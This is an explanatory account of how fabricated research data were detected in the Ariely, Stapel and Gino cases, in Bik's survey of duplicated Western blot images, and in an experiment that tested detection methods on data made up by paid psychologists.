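In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* reporting that people are more honest if they sign a promise to tell the truth at the top of a form instead of the bottom. In one of its three studies, 13,488 customers of a car insurer wrote down the current odometer readings of up to four cars. Drivers have a reason to understate their mileage, because lower mileage means lower premiums. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 miles more than the others,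 a difference of 10%.

In 2020 the same authors and two colleagues reported that they could not replicate the paper's laboratory studies, and they posted the insurance data. They had noticed that the two groups' average odometer readings differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment, and they suggested that the random assignment had gone wrong. Researchers who remain anonymous downloaded the file and found worse problems. In August 2021 they published the evidence with Data Colada, the blog that Simonsohn writes with Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons.

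The distance each customer had driven was the reading on the form minus an earlier one. Real distances cluster around a typical value, with few very short or very long. In this file, every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common: 115 customers had driven their first car less than 500 miles, and 126 had driven theirs between 49,500 and 50,000 miles. Nobody had driven more than 50,000. A spreadsheet's random number function produces this pattern when set to return whole numbers between 0 and 50,000.

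The second, third and fourth cars had the same flat distribution. *Fabrication in a study about honesty* (2024), a peer-reviewed reanalysis, adds that each of the four cars averaged about 25,000 miles, with about the same standard deviation. Households normally drive their main car more than their fourth, and whoever generated the distances left out this difference.

The new odometer readings had too few round numbers, as did the prices in Smeesters's T-shirt study. The older readings, which came from the same customers and so served as reference data, contained many multiples of 100 and 1,000, but the readings from the experiment had no more of them than chance would give. According to the reanalysis, a multiple of 100 was more than 100 times as likely in the older readings.

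Part of the older data was not genuine either. In the column of older readings for the first car, 6,744 numbers were in the font Calibri and 6,744 in Cambria. Nearly every row in one font seemed to have a counterpart in the other. All 22 Calibri customers who had insured four cars could be paired with a Cambria customer whose four readings were each higher by less than 1,000 miles. The same was true of the 12 Calibri customers whose first car had more than 350,000 miles. Data Colada simulated the split into two fonts a million times and never got two halves as similar.

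The Calibri readings included many round numbers and the Cambria readings did not, which helps to show that the Calibri half came first. Data Colada concluded that someone had copied the Calibri rows and added a random number between 0 and 1,000 to each reading, perhaps to hide the copying. The different fonts may have been a side effect of pasting. They drew attention to the duplicates, but a patient reader could have found the near-identical readings without them by sorting the rows.

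Data Colada could not tell how the fabricator produced the difference between the two groups. *Fabrication in a study about honesty* proposes a method that takes only a few steps in a spreadsheet. The fabricator could have started with random distances averaging 25,000 miles, then added 2,500 miles for half of the people who signed at the top and subtracted 2,500 for half of those who signed at the bottom, skipping anyone whose distance would become negative. This would give averages of about 26,250 and 23,750. The gap of 2,500 is close to the published one, but other methods could have produced it too. The reanalysis infers from the crudeness of the work that the fabricator did not expect anyone to examine the file.

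All five authors agreed that the data were fabricated, and the journal retracted the paper. It is not publicly established who fabricated them, and Data Colada wrote that the data alone could not answer that question. Because Ariely was the only author in contact with the insurer, the blog listed three possibilities: Ariely, someone in his laboratory, or someone at the company. In a later post, Data Colada ruled out his four coauthors.

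Ariely denied fabricating anything and said that he had received the data from the company. BuzzFeed News reported that he told Data Colada the spreadsheet was exactly what the company had sent him, but told a reporter he couldn't remember whether the data had arrived as a spreadsheet or as text. The file's properties name him as its creator, but this doesn't show who made up the numbers, because he could have pasted the company's data into a new file. When he sent the spreadsheet to Mazar in 2011, the result was the opposite of what the hypothesis predicted. He told her that he had accidentally switched the labels of the two groups, and she switched them back.

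The insurer, The Hartford, at first said that it could not find any data from the project, but in July 2023 it told NPR that it had. According to Fountain, in *Did an honesty researcher fabricate data?*, the company had given Ariely data on about 3,700 policies, and it said that someone had later manipulated them and added fabricated data. If that is right, even the 6,744 Calibri rows cannot all be genuine. Ariely repeated that he had done nothing with the data beyond getting the file. By his account, reported in Bartlett (2024), *Is Dan Ariely Telling the Truth?*, a Duke University investigation found that he had failed to vet the findings or keep adequate records, but found no evidence that he had fabricated data. Duke would not confirm that the investigation had taken place.

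### Proofreaders with twins

Ariely is also the first author of a 2002 paper on procrastination in *Psychological Science*, written with Klaus Wertenbroch. In one experiment, 60 people each proofread three documents with 100 errors in each. One group had weekly deadlines for three weeks, another chose its own deadlines, and the third had to hand in everything on the final day. The group with weekly deadlines corrected the most errors, and the group with only a final deadline corrected the fewest.

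The economist Kyle Hyndman was a graduate student in 2006 when he asked Ariely for the data and received three spreadsheets. He later came to doubt them, and he and Alberto Bisin reran the proofreading experiment. Hyndman and Bisin (2026), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, found that the deadlines made a negligible difference. They had wanted to include an analysis of the spreadsheets, but Ariely refused permission, arguing among other things that these might not be the actual data.

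Hyndman had meanwhile sent the files to Data Colada. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) first checked that they had the right data by reproducing all nine averages and all nine standard errors in the paper's graphs. They then described four anomalies.

The effect was implausibly large. People with weekly deadlines corrected 136.1 errors on average and people with a final deadline corrected 71.1, a Cohen's d of 2.5. The height difference between men and women has a d of about 1.8. In the weekly group, 90% of people corrected more than 100 errors, while nobody in the final-deadline group did. Proofreading skill varies a great deal between people, so a change of schedule should not separate two groups so cleanly. Effects of this size do occur, but mostly when researchers ask people about something obvious.

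The data also contained copied rows. In the final-deadline group, 18 of the 20 people matched another person in the number of errors they had corrected in each of the three documents. Every matching pair was ten places apart in the list, so subject 1 matched subject 11 and subject 7 matched subject 17. The other two groups had no matches. If each count were equally likely to be any of 20 values, a given pair would match on all three documents only once in 8,000 times. Copying a block of ten rows and then changing something in one of them would produce nine matching pairs, each ten places apart.

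The missing relationships were more widespread. Participants rated the task on five scales, including how much they liked it and how interesting it was, and estimated how many minutes they spent on each document. The replication asked the same questions, so Data Colada could compare the two studies' correlations, after allowing for differences between the groups.

| Answers compared with one another | Correlations in the replication | Correlations in the 2002 data |
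|---|---|---|
| Five ratings of the task | 0.63 to 0.92 | −0.29 to 0.18 |
| Errors corrected in each document | 0.74 to 0.90 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Minutes reported for each document | 0.79 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.17 |

In a sample of 60, unrelated answers will usually have a correlation between about -0.25 and 0.25. The 2002 figures are therefore roughly what someone would get by filling in each column without looking at the others. According to the file, people who proofread the first document well were hardly any better than others at proofreading the second, and people who liked the task did not find it more interesting.

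The last anomaly, also found in the insurance file, was a lack of round numbers. In the replication, 85% of the time estimates were round numbers such as 20 or 30 minutes. In the 2002 data, only 11.7% were, close to the 10% expected from random numbers.

A replication can thus help expose fabrication whether or not it reproduces the original effect. Hyndman and Bisin studied different people at a different university more than 20 years later. Any of these differences might have changed how well deadlines work, but they could hardly explain why liking a task went with finding it interesting in one study and not in the other. The replication was useful as reference data because of questions that had little to do with its main result. The journal's editor, Simine Vazire, made a similar distinction in Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026), saying that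 the replication alone had not been a reason to consider retraction or an investigation.

### Thirteen changed grades

The paper's other main experiment compared two sections of an executive course at MIT, with 99 students in all. One section had evenly spaced deadlines for three short papers, and students in the other chose their own. The section with the imposed deadlines got better grades. The paper also reported that students who spread out their own deadlines did better than those who did not, which suggested that the difference came from the timing of the deadlines.

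In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026), Data Colada tried to work out how the instructor had calculated the final grades. The spreadsheet listed each student's final grade and its five components, such as the exam and the final project. The bloggers used linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict one column from the others. If a final grade is a weighted average of its components, the regression should predict it perfectly. Across both sections, the components accounted for only 56.5% of the variation in final grades.

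This could have an innocent explanation, since an instructor may adjust grades without writing down why, or use different weights in different sections. When Data Colada ran the regression on each section separately, it predicted final grades perfectly in the section with imposed deadlines. Four components counted for 20% each, and everybody had received full marks for the fifth, participation. In the other section, the regression gave three components negative weights, which would mean that a better exam lowered the final grade.

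Data Colada applied the rule from the first section to all 49 students in the second. For 36 students, it gave the exact final grade in the spreadsheet. For the other 13, the final grade was off by −20, −10, −6, +4 or +10. A different set of weights would not produce 36 perfect matches and 13 whole-number gaps. It looked as if someone had typed new grades over the old ones, and all but one of the changes favored the paper's hypothesis.

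An earlier draft confirmed the reconstruction. In 2001 INSEAD, Wertenbroch's business school, had posted a version of the paper that reported t = 2.92 for the difference between the two sections' average grades. The published paper reports t = 3.03 for the same comparison. The bloggers got 3.03 from the grades in the spreadsheet and 2.92 from their recalculated grades. So the recalculated grades were almost certainly the original ones, and someone had changed them after the authors first submitted the paper. The 13 changes cancel out, leaving the section's average at 85.76, so comparing only the averages would not have revealed them.

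The 2001 draft did not contain the finding about students who spread out their own deadlines. Wertenbroch still had the journal's reviews from that year and sent them to Data Colada. One reviewer had asked the authors to show that people who chose deadlines like the imposed ones did about as well as people who had them imposed. In the recalculated grades, the students who chose such deadlines did worse.

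The fabricator seems to have considered the group averages, which readers could compare, but not the relationship between a final grade and its components. That relationship was in the same spreadsheet and was more exact than any correlation between opinions. Nobody needed reference data to check it, because the other section's grades showed how the components determined the final grade.

Data Colada concluded that someone had tampered with the data from both experiments but did not say who. Wertenbroch wrote that he had never had access to the data, that the evidence of tampering was convincing, and that much or all of the data were false. He asked the journal to retract the paper. In *An Update* (2026), posted on August 7, Ariely acknowledged "serious anomalies" and said that neither his records nor his memory were good enough to answer the questions about them. In a video on August 31,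 he said that the data could not be trusted and that he was not sure how this had happened. *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on September 2, 2026, citing the replication and both of Data Colada's posts.

### Duplicated images

Copying is even more tempting when the data are images. Many biology papers show Western blots, in which proteins appear as dark bands on a pale background. Real blots have many smears, specks and slightly crooked edges, which would be hard to draw convincingly by hand. Reusing an old blot with a new label is much quicker and easier.

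The microbiologist Elisabeth Bik searched for such reuse by eye, looking at figures on journals' websites and using software only to adjust the colors of suspicious images. *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016) covered 20,621 papers that mentioned Western blots, published in 40 journals from 1995 to 2014. Casadevall and Fang then checked Bik's findings, and a paper counted only if all three agreed. They found duplicated images presented as different experiments in 782 papers, or 3.8%.

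| Type of duplication | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same image used twice | 230 | 29% |
| An image shifted, rotated or flipped | 356 | 46% |
| Parts of an image copied, covered or otherwise altered | 196 | 25% |

The same image can easily appear twice because somebody picked the wrong file. Rotating an image or cloning a single band takes more effort, so Bik and colleagues thought papers with these changes were somewhat more likely to involve misconduct. But two photographs of neighboring parts of one specimen can overlap by mistake. Rotation may also be meant to disguise the copy, as the random miles were in the insurance file.

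For 559 of the problem papers, the researchers checked other papers by the first and last authors, and in 39% of cases they found at least one more with duplicated images. The repetition could reflect dishonesty or careless habits in preparing figures.

The true share is probably higher than 3.8%. Bik could report only what she noticed, and she compared images only within each paper, so she would have missed any that an author reused across papers. Her search would not have caught Schön's repeated noise, which appeared in separate papers.

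The share of papers with duplicated images ranged from 0.3% in the *Journal of Cell Biology* to 12.4% in the *International Journal of Oncology*. The *Journal of Cell Biology* was one of the first journals to inspect the images in every manuscript before publication. Its low figure may show that inspection works, but authors with something to hide may also have sent their papers elsewhere.

A later study by Bik, Fang and colleagues, *Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication*, examined 960 papers from the journal *Molecular and Cellular Biology* and found duplicated images in 59. The journal's follow-up led to 41 corrections and 5 retractions, and it took no action on the other 13. Bik and colleagues concluded that most of the duplications were errors made while preparing the figures.

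## Original records and the people who hold them

Bik could see that two images matched, but she would have needed the laboratory's own records to learn which experiment they came from. A genuine study produces such records as a by-product. Even the tea experiment would leave a room booking, messages arranging times, eight handwritten word lists and eight people who remember taking part. A larger study adds assistants, payments to participants, logs from several computers and perhaps a survey company. Together these make up the data's provenance, the documented history of who made each file, when, and who changed it.

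Other people hold many of these records, so it is hard for a fabricator to prepare for a check against them. A fabricator can run a digit test and adjust the numbers until they pass, but cannot find out in advance what a survey company will tell a suspicious colleague who calls. Such a call led to LaCour's exposure.

What a fabricator has to hide depends on whether the study took place. Someone who invents a whole study leaves no original file to compare with the false one, but has to explain where the participants, forms and assistants are. If the study was real and only the data were altered, the fabricator can point to real participants, but the unaltered numbers may survive in an assistant's mailbox or on a server. Schön avoided that risk by deleting his raw data. A fabricator can also keep everyone away from the records, or forge new ones.

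### Stapel's schools

Diederik Stapel, a dean at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, kept everyone away from his data. In 2011, Scientific American described his studies of power and stereotyping as eye-catching and widely covered in the press. A university committee led by the psycholinguist Willem Levelt investigated him and described his methods in an interim report (Levelt, Groenhuijsen and Hagenaars, 2011, *Interim-rapportage inzake door Prof. Dr. D.A. Stapel gemaakte inbreuk op wetenschappelijke integriteit*).

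Stapel usually worked with one other person, often a doctoral student. Together they developed a theory and spent weeks or months designing an experiment to test it. The student prepared the questionnaires, the pictures and the sweets that would reward the children. At Stapel's request, the student often also drew up a table of the results they expected. The materials then often went into Stapel's car for him to take to a school.

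Stapel made up the data without running an experiment, and a few weeks later he gave the student a complete file, or sometimes only finished tables of means and test results. The student had often given him a table of expected results, so he knew what the student hoped to see.

He had an answer for anyone who wanted to see more.

| Request | Stapel's answer |
|---|---|
| To run the experiment, or watch it | Analysis and writing were a better use of the student's time, and the schools would deal only with him |
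| To see the completed questionnaires | The schools had already entered the answers into a computer, and nobody had room to store the paper |
| To know which schools took part | A vague description, and a ban on contacting them, because other researchers would swamp them with requests |
| To use the data on the laboratory computer | If everyone had access, it might catch a virus |

Accurate details made these answers believable. Stapel planned the imaginary experiments around exams and school holidays. He described the type, location and curriculum of a school well enough for people to look it up online, and some did. They could confirm the description, but only the school could have told them whether Stapel had ever been there. If they kept asking, he said they owed him trust. Students who were too critical risked losing the collaboration or their chance of a doctoral position.

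Stapel chose his junior researchers carefully and befriended them, inviting them to dinner and going with them to the theater. Because each worked with him alone, they assumed that his arrangement was normal in social psychology. Colleagues in the department would have known it was not, but they did not realize that Stapel was collecting the data instead of the students. Neither did the dissertation committees, because the students wrote that "we" had collected the data, as authors customarily do.

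He also told people in Groningen, where he had been a professor until 2006, that data came from the Tilburg laboratory, and he told people in Tilburg that data came from Groningen. He offered colleagues old data sets that suited their current work perfectly. At least once, after a journal had commented on a paper, he took the data back for further analysis. The file was later found to contain about ten new observations, which made the results support every hypothesis.

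Some of the experiments would have been almost impossible to carry out in a school. Some required pupils to compare buckets of water kept at constant temperatures, and others would have needed one or two trained experimenters for each child. According to the interim report, nobody asked how the schools managed to run them.

### Doubts that came to nothing

The data were also strange. Nearly all the hypotheses were confirmed, the effects were very large, and hardly any answers were missing, although in nearly every paper survey some people skip a question. Stapel seems to have typed in numbers by guesswork and copied and pasted whole columns. Sorting the rows by one variable sometimes revealed two identical columns. Supposedly independent replications had exactly the same means and standard deviations. Two measures that had always risen together in other research were negatively correlated.

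Colleagues credited these results to his talent and called his data "too good to be true" as a compliment. Those who could not repeat his findings blamed their own lack of skill, as many physicists had done when they could not repeat Schön's.

A few people did suspect Stapel. At Groningen, one young researcher kept asking for the raw data until they had a heated argument, in which Stapel suggested the researcher was questioning his competence. Scientific American's *Reluctance to act on suspicions about fellow scientists*, which quotes a New York Times Magazine article, describes a graduate student who noticed anomalies in three experiments in 2010 and asked for the raw data. Stapel said he no longer had them. At Tilburg, three young researchers told faculty administrators about irregularities in his data sets, and two professors separately noticed data that looked too good to be true. None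 of this led to an investigation.

One reason was that students had no safe person to tell. National guidelines called for a confidential adviser who was not on the university's board, but at Tilburg the adviser was the rector, the head of the university. A student without firm proof was unlikely to go to the rector, especially about Stapel, a dean whom the board strongly supported. The alternative was to tell a professor, who might be close to him.

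The doubters also had only fragments of evidence. Levelt's committee concluded that no official had ever had evidence strong enough to require opening a case. Stapel's habit of working with people one at a time probably helped keep the doubters from combining what they knew.

Three other young researchers in the department watched him for months and noticed improbable patterns in the data that others had missed. In late August 2011 they took their evidence to the head of the department, who went straight to the rector. The rector spoke to the three researchers immediately. Tilburg suspended Stapel in early September and dismissed him soon afterward. All three researchers depended on the department for their careers. The interim report praises the six young people who had raised doubts for showing more courage and alertness than the professors.

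### Statistics after a confession

Stapel confessed soon after the university confronted him, and in September 2011 he supplied a list of the papers he remembered faking. Most of the statistical work came later. Levelt's committee examined his years at Tilburg, Ed Noort's covered Groningen, and Pieter Drenth's covered Amsterdam, where Stapel had earned his doctorate.

*Falende wetenschap* (2012), the final report of the Levelt, Drenth and Noort Committees, explains that Stapel's confession and the list were almost enough to declare a paper fraudulent. But he had warned that his memory might be wrong, so the committees and their statisticians examined everything that survived.

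| Committee | Papers reporting experiments | Papers with surviving data |
|---|---|---|
| Levelt (Tilburg) | 46 | 38 |
| Noort (Groningen) | 45 | 29 |
| Drenth (Amsterdam) | 32 | 0 |

Most of the surviving data were already in computer files. Completed questionnaires, the closest thing to an original record, turned up for only two of the Tilburg papers. Univers, Tilburg's university newspaper, reported that Stapel rarely kept his data for the five years the committee recommended. The Amsterdam data had been destroyed, in line with the Dutch code of conduct.

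Where they could, the committees compared the data file, the questionnaire, the emails and the published paper. For instance, they checked whether every variable in the file appeared in the questionnaire. Most mismatches had a good explanation or came from carelessness, and the committees suspected fabrication only when neither applied.

The committees investigating Diederik Stapel found fraud beyond reasonable doubt in 55 publications, 34 of them from the Tilburg committee's share. Drenth, Levelt and Noort later wrote in a letter to *The Psychologist* that of 137 publications, 55 were fraudulent and another 10 showed serious evidence of fraud, and that 10 dissertations were at least partly fraudulent. The University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) counts 11 publications with serious evidence of fraud instead of 10. These were older papers for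 which no data survived. Stapel denied having faked anything in Amsterdam, so Drenth's committee had neither records nor a confession and could only say how improbable the published results were.

One sign of fraud was the unusually large effects in Stapel's papers. To find out what was normal, master's students collected 158 values of Cohen's d, averaging 0.69, from two leading journals where he often published. In those journals, the experimental treatment accounted for 22% of the variation in the outcome on average, but in some of Stapel's papers it accounted for 85% or 95%.

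Another sign was results that agreed too well with a prediction of no difference. One paper reported 24 tests comparing an experimental group with a control group, and the F statistic was below 1 in every one. F compares the variation between groups with the variation inside them. With two groups and no real difference, it falls below 1 about 68% of the time. If the tests were independent, all 24 would do so about once in 10,000 times (0.68²⁴).

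The committees also looked at chains of cause and effect. Suppose an experimenter frightens half the participants and measures everyone's fear, then everyone's generosity. If fright changes generosity only through fear, its effect on generosity equals its effect on fear multiplied by the effect of fear on generosity. Standardized effects of 0.6 and 0.5 would give 0.3, so fright should affect generosity less than it affects fear. Someone who invents the columns one pair at a time can easily make the effect on generosity larger than the effect on fear. When the committees found this pattern in Stapel's papers, they examined the data more closely.

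These checks worked well on Stapel, but the committees already knew that he had faked many studies, and they often inspected a data file closely because they had some other reason to suspect it. His case therefore does not show how well the checks would detect a fabricator whom nobody suspected. The committees also attributed the anomalies to Stapel's simple methods, which they distinguished from statistically advanced ones.

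### Should the field have noticed?

The committees blamed others as well as Stapel. Seventy coauthors, many journal reviewers and 18 dissertation committees had worked on or reviewed his papers, and almost none of these people remarked on the impossibilities and sloppiness. The final report, as quoted by the University of Groningen, described "a general culture of careless, selective and uncritical handling of research and data." Error Statistics' *Some Statistical Dirty Laundry* (2013) highlights interviewees who defended their breaches of scientific method by saying "that is what I have learned in practice."

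Social psychologists objected, and Wolfgang Stroebe, an emeritus professor at Utrecht University, argued that the committees were judging with hindsight (Stroebe, *The Levelt critique of social psychology is "sloppy science"*). The reviewers had read single papers by a leading researcher with a spotless reputation, while the committees had all his work and knew that much of it was false. Fraud is also rare, and fabricators tend to predict plausible effects.

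Stroebe added that reviewers in other fields were no better at catching fraud. He and two colleagues had analyzed 40 major fraud cases, few of them in psychology, and peer review had exposed hardly any. In 1981 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a paper by the medical researcher John Darsee and a coauthor that included a family tree in which a 17-year-old father had children aged 8, 7, 5 and 4, but this did not lead people to conclude that medicine as a whole was sloppy.

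This is a good defense of the reviewers, and Levelt's committee had conceded that many of the oddities became clear only in retrospect. It is a weaker defense of the people around Stapel, because six young researchers and two professors became suspicious without hindsight. Drenth, Levelt and Noort largely agreed with their critics about the comparison with other fields. They replied that Stapel's papers did not represent social psychology, that their assignment had not included comparing disciplines, and that such a comparison would probably have shown the same problems elsewhere.

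### Earlier files in the Gino case

Francesca Gino, a Harvard Business School professor who studied ethics, wrote the paper on signing at the top of a form with four coauthors. In 2021 Data Colada's bloggers told Harvard that they had found evidence of fraud in four papers she had coauthored, including that one. The insurance study was Ariely's part of the paper, and the allegation against Gino concerned a different experiment. *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino's Tenure Case* (Flaherty, 2026) reports that Harvard placed her on leave in 2023 and revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies any misconduct.

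Stapel's imaginary studies had no original data, but the experiments in Gino's papers did, and earlier versions of the files still existed. Some came from a research assistant and others from Qualtrics, an online survey service. Harvard hired a forensic firm to compare them with the published data, and extracts from the firm's findings became public as exhibits in a lawsuit Gino filed. In *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2023) used these extracts to check their own suspicions.

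In the signing experiment, the bloggers had flagged eight participant numbers because some rows were out of order and one participant, number 49, appeared twice with identical personal details. The firm could match 90 of the 101 published rows to the assistant's file, and all eight flagged participants were among the 11 it could not match. If the bloggers had chosen eight rows at random, the chance of this would have been about one in a billion.

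Participant number 13 also appeared twice, but with different ages and college majors, so the bloggers had attributed this to a typing error. The assistant's original file contained two participants numbered 13, which supported that explanation, but only one numbered 49, which supported the bloggers' suspicion. Using the original, the firm also found unexplained changes in 52% of the responses, many of which the bloggers had missed.

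The other papers gave similar results. One study had reported that Harvard students wanted cleaning products more after arguing against their own opinion. The firm could not trace 25 of the study's published rows to any survey, and those rows supported the hypothesis very strongly. The effect disappeared in the data from Qualtrics. In a study of cheating and creativity, certain cells that were shaded gray in an earlier spreadsheet had changed from 0 to 1 in the published version. The file properties of both spreadsheets list Gino as the person who created and last saved them, though this identifies an account, not who was using it.

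The most detailed comparison concerns a 2020 paper on professional networking. In one of its studies, 599 people wrote about their duties, their hopes or the previous day. They then rated on seven scales how dirty or impure a networking event would make them feel, and described their feelings in a few words. The researchers expected people who wrote about duties to feel the most impure. Because each participant had written something unique, the firm could match the published rows to the originals exactly, and it found 168 altered rows.

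Simmons (2024), in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, analyzes the 104 in which the impurity ratings had changed.

| What participants wrote about | Change from the original to the published ratings | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | All 1s became all 2s | 58 |
| Duties | All 1s became all 3s | 18 |
| Duties | Other increases | 12 |
| Hopes | High ratings became very low | 16 |

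All of these changes favored the hypothesis. Gino suggested that an assistant might have made honest errors while cleaning the data, but such errors would be unlikely to go so consistently in one direction.

Her other explanation was that the published data were genuine and that somebody with access to her Qualtrics account had altered the originals to hurt her. An original record is useful only if nobody has tampered with it, so Simmons tested this explanation against the participants' own words. Participant 538, who described the event as "dirty", gave it the highest possible impurity ratings in the Qualtrics data but the lowest in the published data. Across the 104 altered rows, negative descriptions went with high impurity ratings in the Qualtrics data, as one would expect, but the relationship was reversed in the published data. If Gino's explanation were right, the participants would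 have given ratings that contradicted their own descriptions, and the intruder would have changed the ratings to match.

Simmons was a defendant in Gino's lawsuit when he wrote this, so he had an interest in the outcome. But readers can check his argument against Harvard's full report, which is public. Judge Myong Joun ordered its release in March 2024, with redactions, after the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press and The New Yorker asked for it.

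### A file offered in her defense

On October 1, 2023, Gino announced on her website that Harvard had used the wrong file to investigate the signing experiment. She said she had found the right one, and that it matched the published results completely. This match cannot show that the file is genuine, because anyone forging an original would start from the published data, so the file's history matters more. Harvard calls it the "Cover-Up File" and claims that Gino fabricated it and put it on her laptop.

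*Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) explains the evidence from Julian Ackert, a forensic expert Harvard hired. Harvard copied Gino's work laptop in 2021 and again in 2024. The 2024 copy contained the file, but the file with the same name in the same folder of the 2021 copy had different contents.

The next step was to find out when the new file had arrived. A Mac stores two dates for when somebody last modified an Excel spreadsheet. One is inside the spreadsheet itself, and the other is in the catalog that the operating system, macOS, keeps of all its files. Simonsohn's argument about these dates runs as follows:

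1. Saving a spreadsheet updates both dates, so they match.
2. Copying a spreadsheet updates only the macOS date, which then becomes the later of the two.
3. Nobody can copy a version of a spreadsheet before saving it, so the macOS date can be later than the Excel date but not earlier.
4. The Excel date of the disputed file was September 23, 2023, but its macOS date was July 17, 2010.
5. Ordinary saving and copying cannot produce this order. Ackert concluded that somebody had manually set the macOS date back by 13 years.

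The laptop's activity log records that on September 23, 2023, somebody opened the laptop at 5:31 PM, plugged in a USB drive a minute later, and copied the file from it 18 seconds after that. The new file replaced an old one of the same name, and because a Mac asks for confirmation before overwriting a file, the user must have agreed. The user name stored in the new file did not match the work laptop's, and Ackert believes it belonged to a personal laptop that Gino had bought in 2023.

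On Friday, July 16, 2010, a research assistant emailed Gino the data from the signing experiment, and Gino saved the file at 6:43 PM on Saturday. By 4:30 PM on Sunday she had sent her coauthors results from a version with 101 participants instead of 98 and many changed values. If the assistant's file was clean, somebody altered the data within 22 hours of Gino saving it, while she had them. The date matters because a file with the altered data and Saturday's date would suggest that the anomalies were already there when she received it.

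The assistant sent the same data again nine days later, because she was using one spreadsheet for two studies. The anomalies were still absent. Ackert argued that she was unlikely to have kept using the clean data if she had helped change them. She also did not write the second email with an inquiry in mind.

Gino denies all of this. In a sworn statement, she said that neither she nor anyone acting for her had backdated a file or destroyed evidence. She said the file was genuine and that she had found it around the summer of 2023 among materials stored in her former office. That would explain why the 2021 copy of her laptop lacked the file. It could also explain the Excel date, since she might have opened and resaved the file. But saving it in 2023 should have updated the macOS date too, so her account doesn't explain the 2010 date.

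If Harvard is right, the forger knew investigators would check dates and changed the most visible one. Someone with more skill might also have changed the Excel date, the user name and perhaps even the log, but could not have changed the copy that Harvard had made in 2021.

People who hold relevant information may also decline to share it. According to Ackert, Gino shared the file with Benjamin Edelman, a former Harvard Business School professor with a law degree who has advised her. Edelman refused to answer Harvard's questions about it, citing attorney-client privilege. Harvard asked the court in Massachusetts to compel him to answer, but the court ruled that Harvard should have applied in Washington State, where he lives.

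### What the court has decided

Gino sued Harvard and the Data Colada bloggers in August 2023. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported that Judge Joun dismissed her defamation claims in September 2024. Flaherty explains that Gino was a public figure and had not shown that her accusers acted with malice, which American law requires of public figures in defamation cases.

On November 2, 2026, Joun granted Harvard summary judgment on all eight of Gino's claims still before him, according to Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*. Summary judgment is a decision without a trial, which a judge can give when the evidence would not allow a reasonable jury to find for the other side. Joun held that no reasonable jury could conclude that Harvard had revoked her tenure dishonestly or without a reasonable basis, removed her too early, or seriously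 violated the procedures in her contract. He also found too little evidence that Harvard had acted because of her sex or in retaliation for her lawsuit. Harvard had adopted a new misconduct policy as it began to look into her work, and he thought the timing deserved scrutiny but did not prove that Harvard had aimed the policy at her.

The ruling was about how Harvard had treated Gino. Joun emphasized that he was not deciding whether she had committed research misconduct.

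Later that month Gino asked the judge to reconsider only her claim for breach of contract. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) report in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* that she argued he had applied the wrong standard, one that neither side had proposed. If he declines, she wants him to refer the case to the highest court in Massachusetts or allow an immediate appeal. She also says that Harvard's finding on the 2020 paper relied on a timeline of computer files that both sides' forensic experts disputed.

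The ruling left in place Harvard's defamation counterclaim, in which the university alleges that she gave it a falsified data set to rebut the accusations. At the end of November 2026, the counterclaim was still pending, as was a request for sanctions over her alleged destruction of evidence. Joun had not entered a final judgment, and no court had ruled on whether the data set was genuine. The court is expected to hold a hearing on the sanctions request.

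## How well the methods work on people paid to beat them

No court has ruled on whether Gino's disputed file is genuine, and many misconduct cases leave a similar doubt. Researchers who commission fake data know which datasets are fake, so they can count how many a method catches and how many genuine ones it flags by mistake. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (Hartgerink, Voelkel, Wicherts and colleagues, 2019) reports two such experiments. The researchers paid psychologists to fabricate data and offered a bonus for the data that were hardest to detect. Participants knew that the researchers would run statistical tests, but not which ones.

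### Inventing averages

The first experiment used the anchoring effect, in which a number mentioned in a question pulls people's answers toward it. Participants made up data for four studies in which people saw a low or a high number and then estimated a quantity, such as the distance from San Francisco to New York or the population of Chicago. Each study had four groups of 25 (men and women, low number and high number), and participants invented a mean and standard deviation for each group, 32 figures in all. The made-up results had to show that the high number raised the estimates and that men and women reacted alike. A spreadsheet calculated the results as participants typed and showed a check mark when the figures supported these hypotheses.

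Thirty-nine psychologists sent in fabricated data. Each could claim a $30 gift card, and the three best fabricators won another $50. The researchers compared these data with genuine results from 36 laboratories that had run the same four studies for Many Labs, a large replication project. They trusted the Many Labs results because many people had shared the work and no individual had much to gain by cheating.

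They summarized each method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen fabricated data set as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 39 fabricated sets and 36 genuine ones form 1,404 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.83 means that the fabricated set looked more suspicious in about 1,160 of them, counting each tie as half.

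An investigator also has to decide how suspicious is suspicious enough. The counts below use a p-value of 0.01 as the cutoff.

| Method | AUROC | Fabricated sets flagged (of 39) | Genuine sets flagged (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between men and women too small | 0.50 | 12 | 6 |
| Anchor affects men and women too equally | 0.52 | 11 | 8 |
| All standard deviations too similar (by their standard deviation) | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
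| All standard deviations too similar (by their range) | 0.54 | 39 | 36 |
| Comparable standard deviations too similar (by their range) | 0.83 | 9 | 0 |
| Planned combination of tests | 0.58 | 19 | 16 |

Checking whether results were too close to "no difference" had helped to expose Fujii, but it was useless here because the participants did not produce too many high p-values. One reason may be that the spreadsheet displayed every p-value, so they could adjust their figures until the results looked natural. Hartgerink points out that in the Stapel and Förster cases, the excessive regularity was in patterns that the papers did not print, such as the similarity of means from different experiments.

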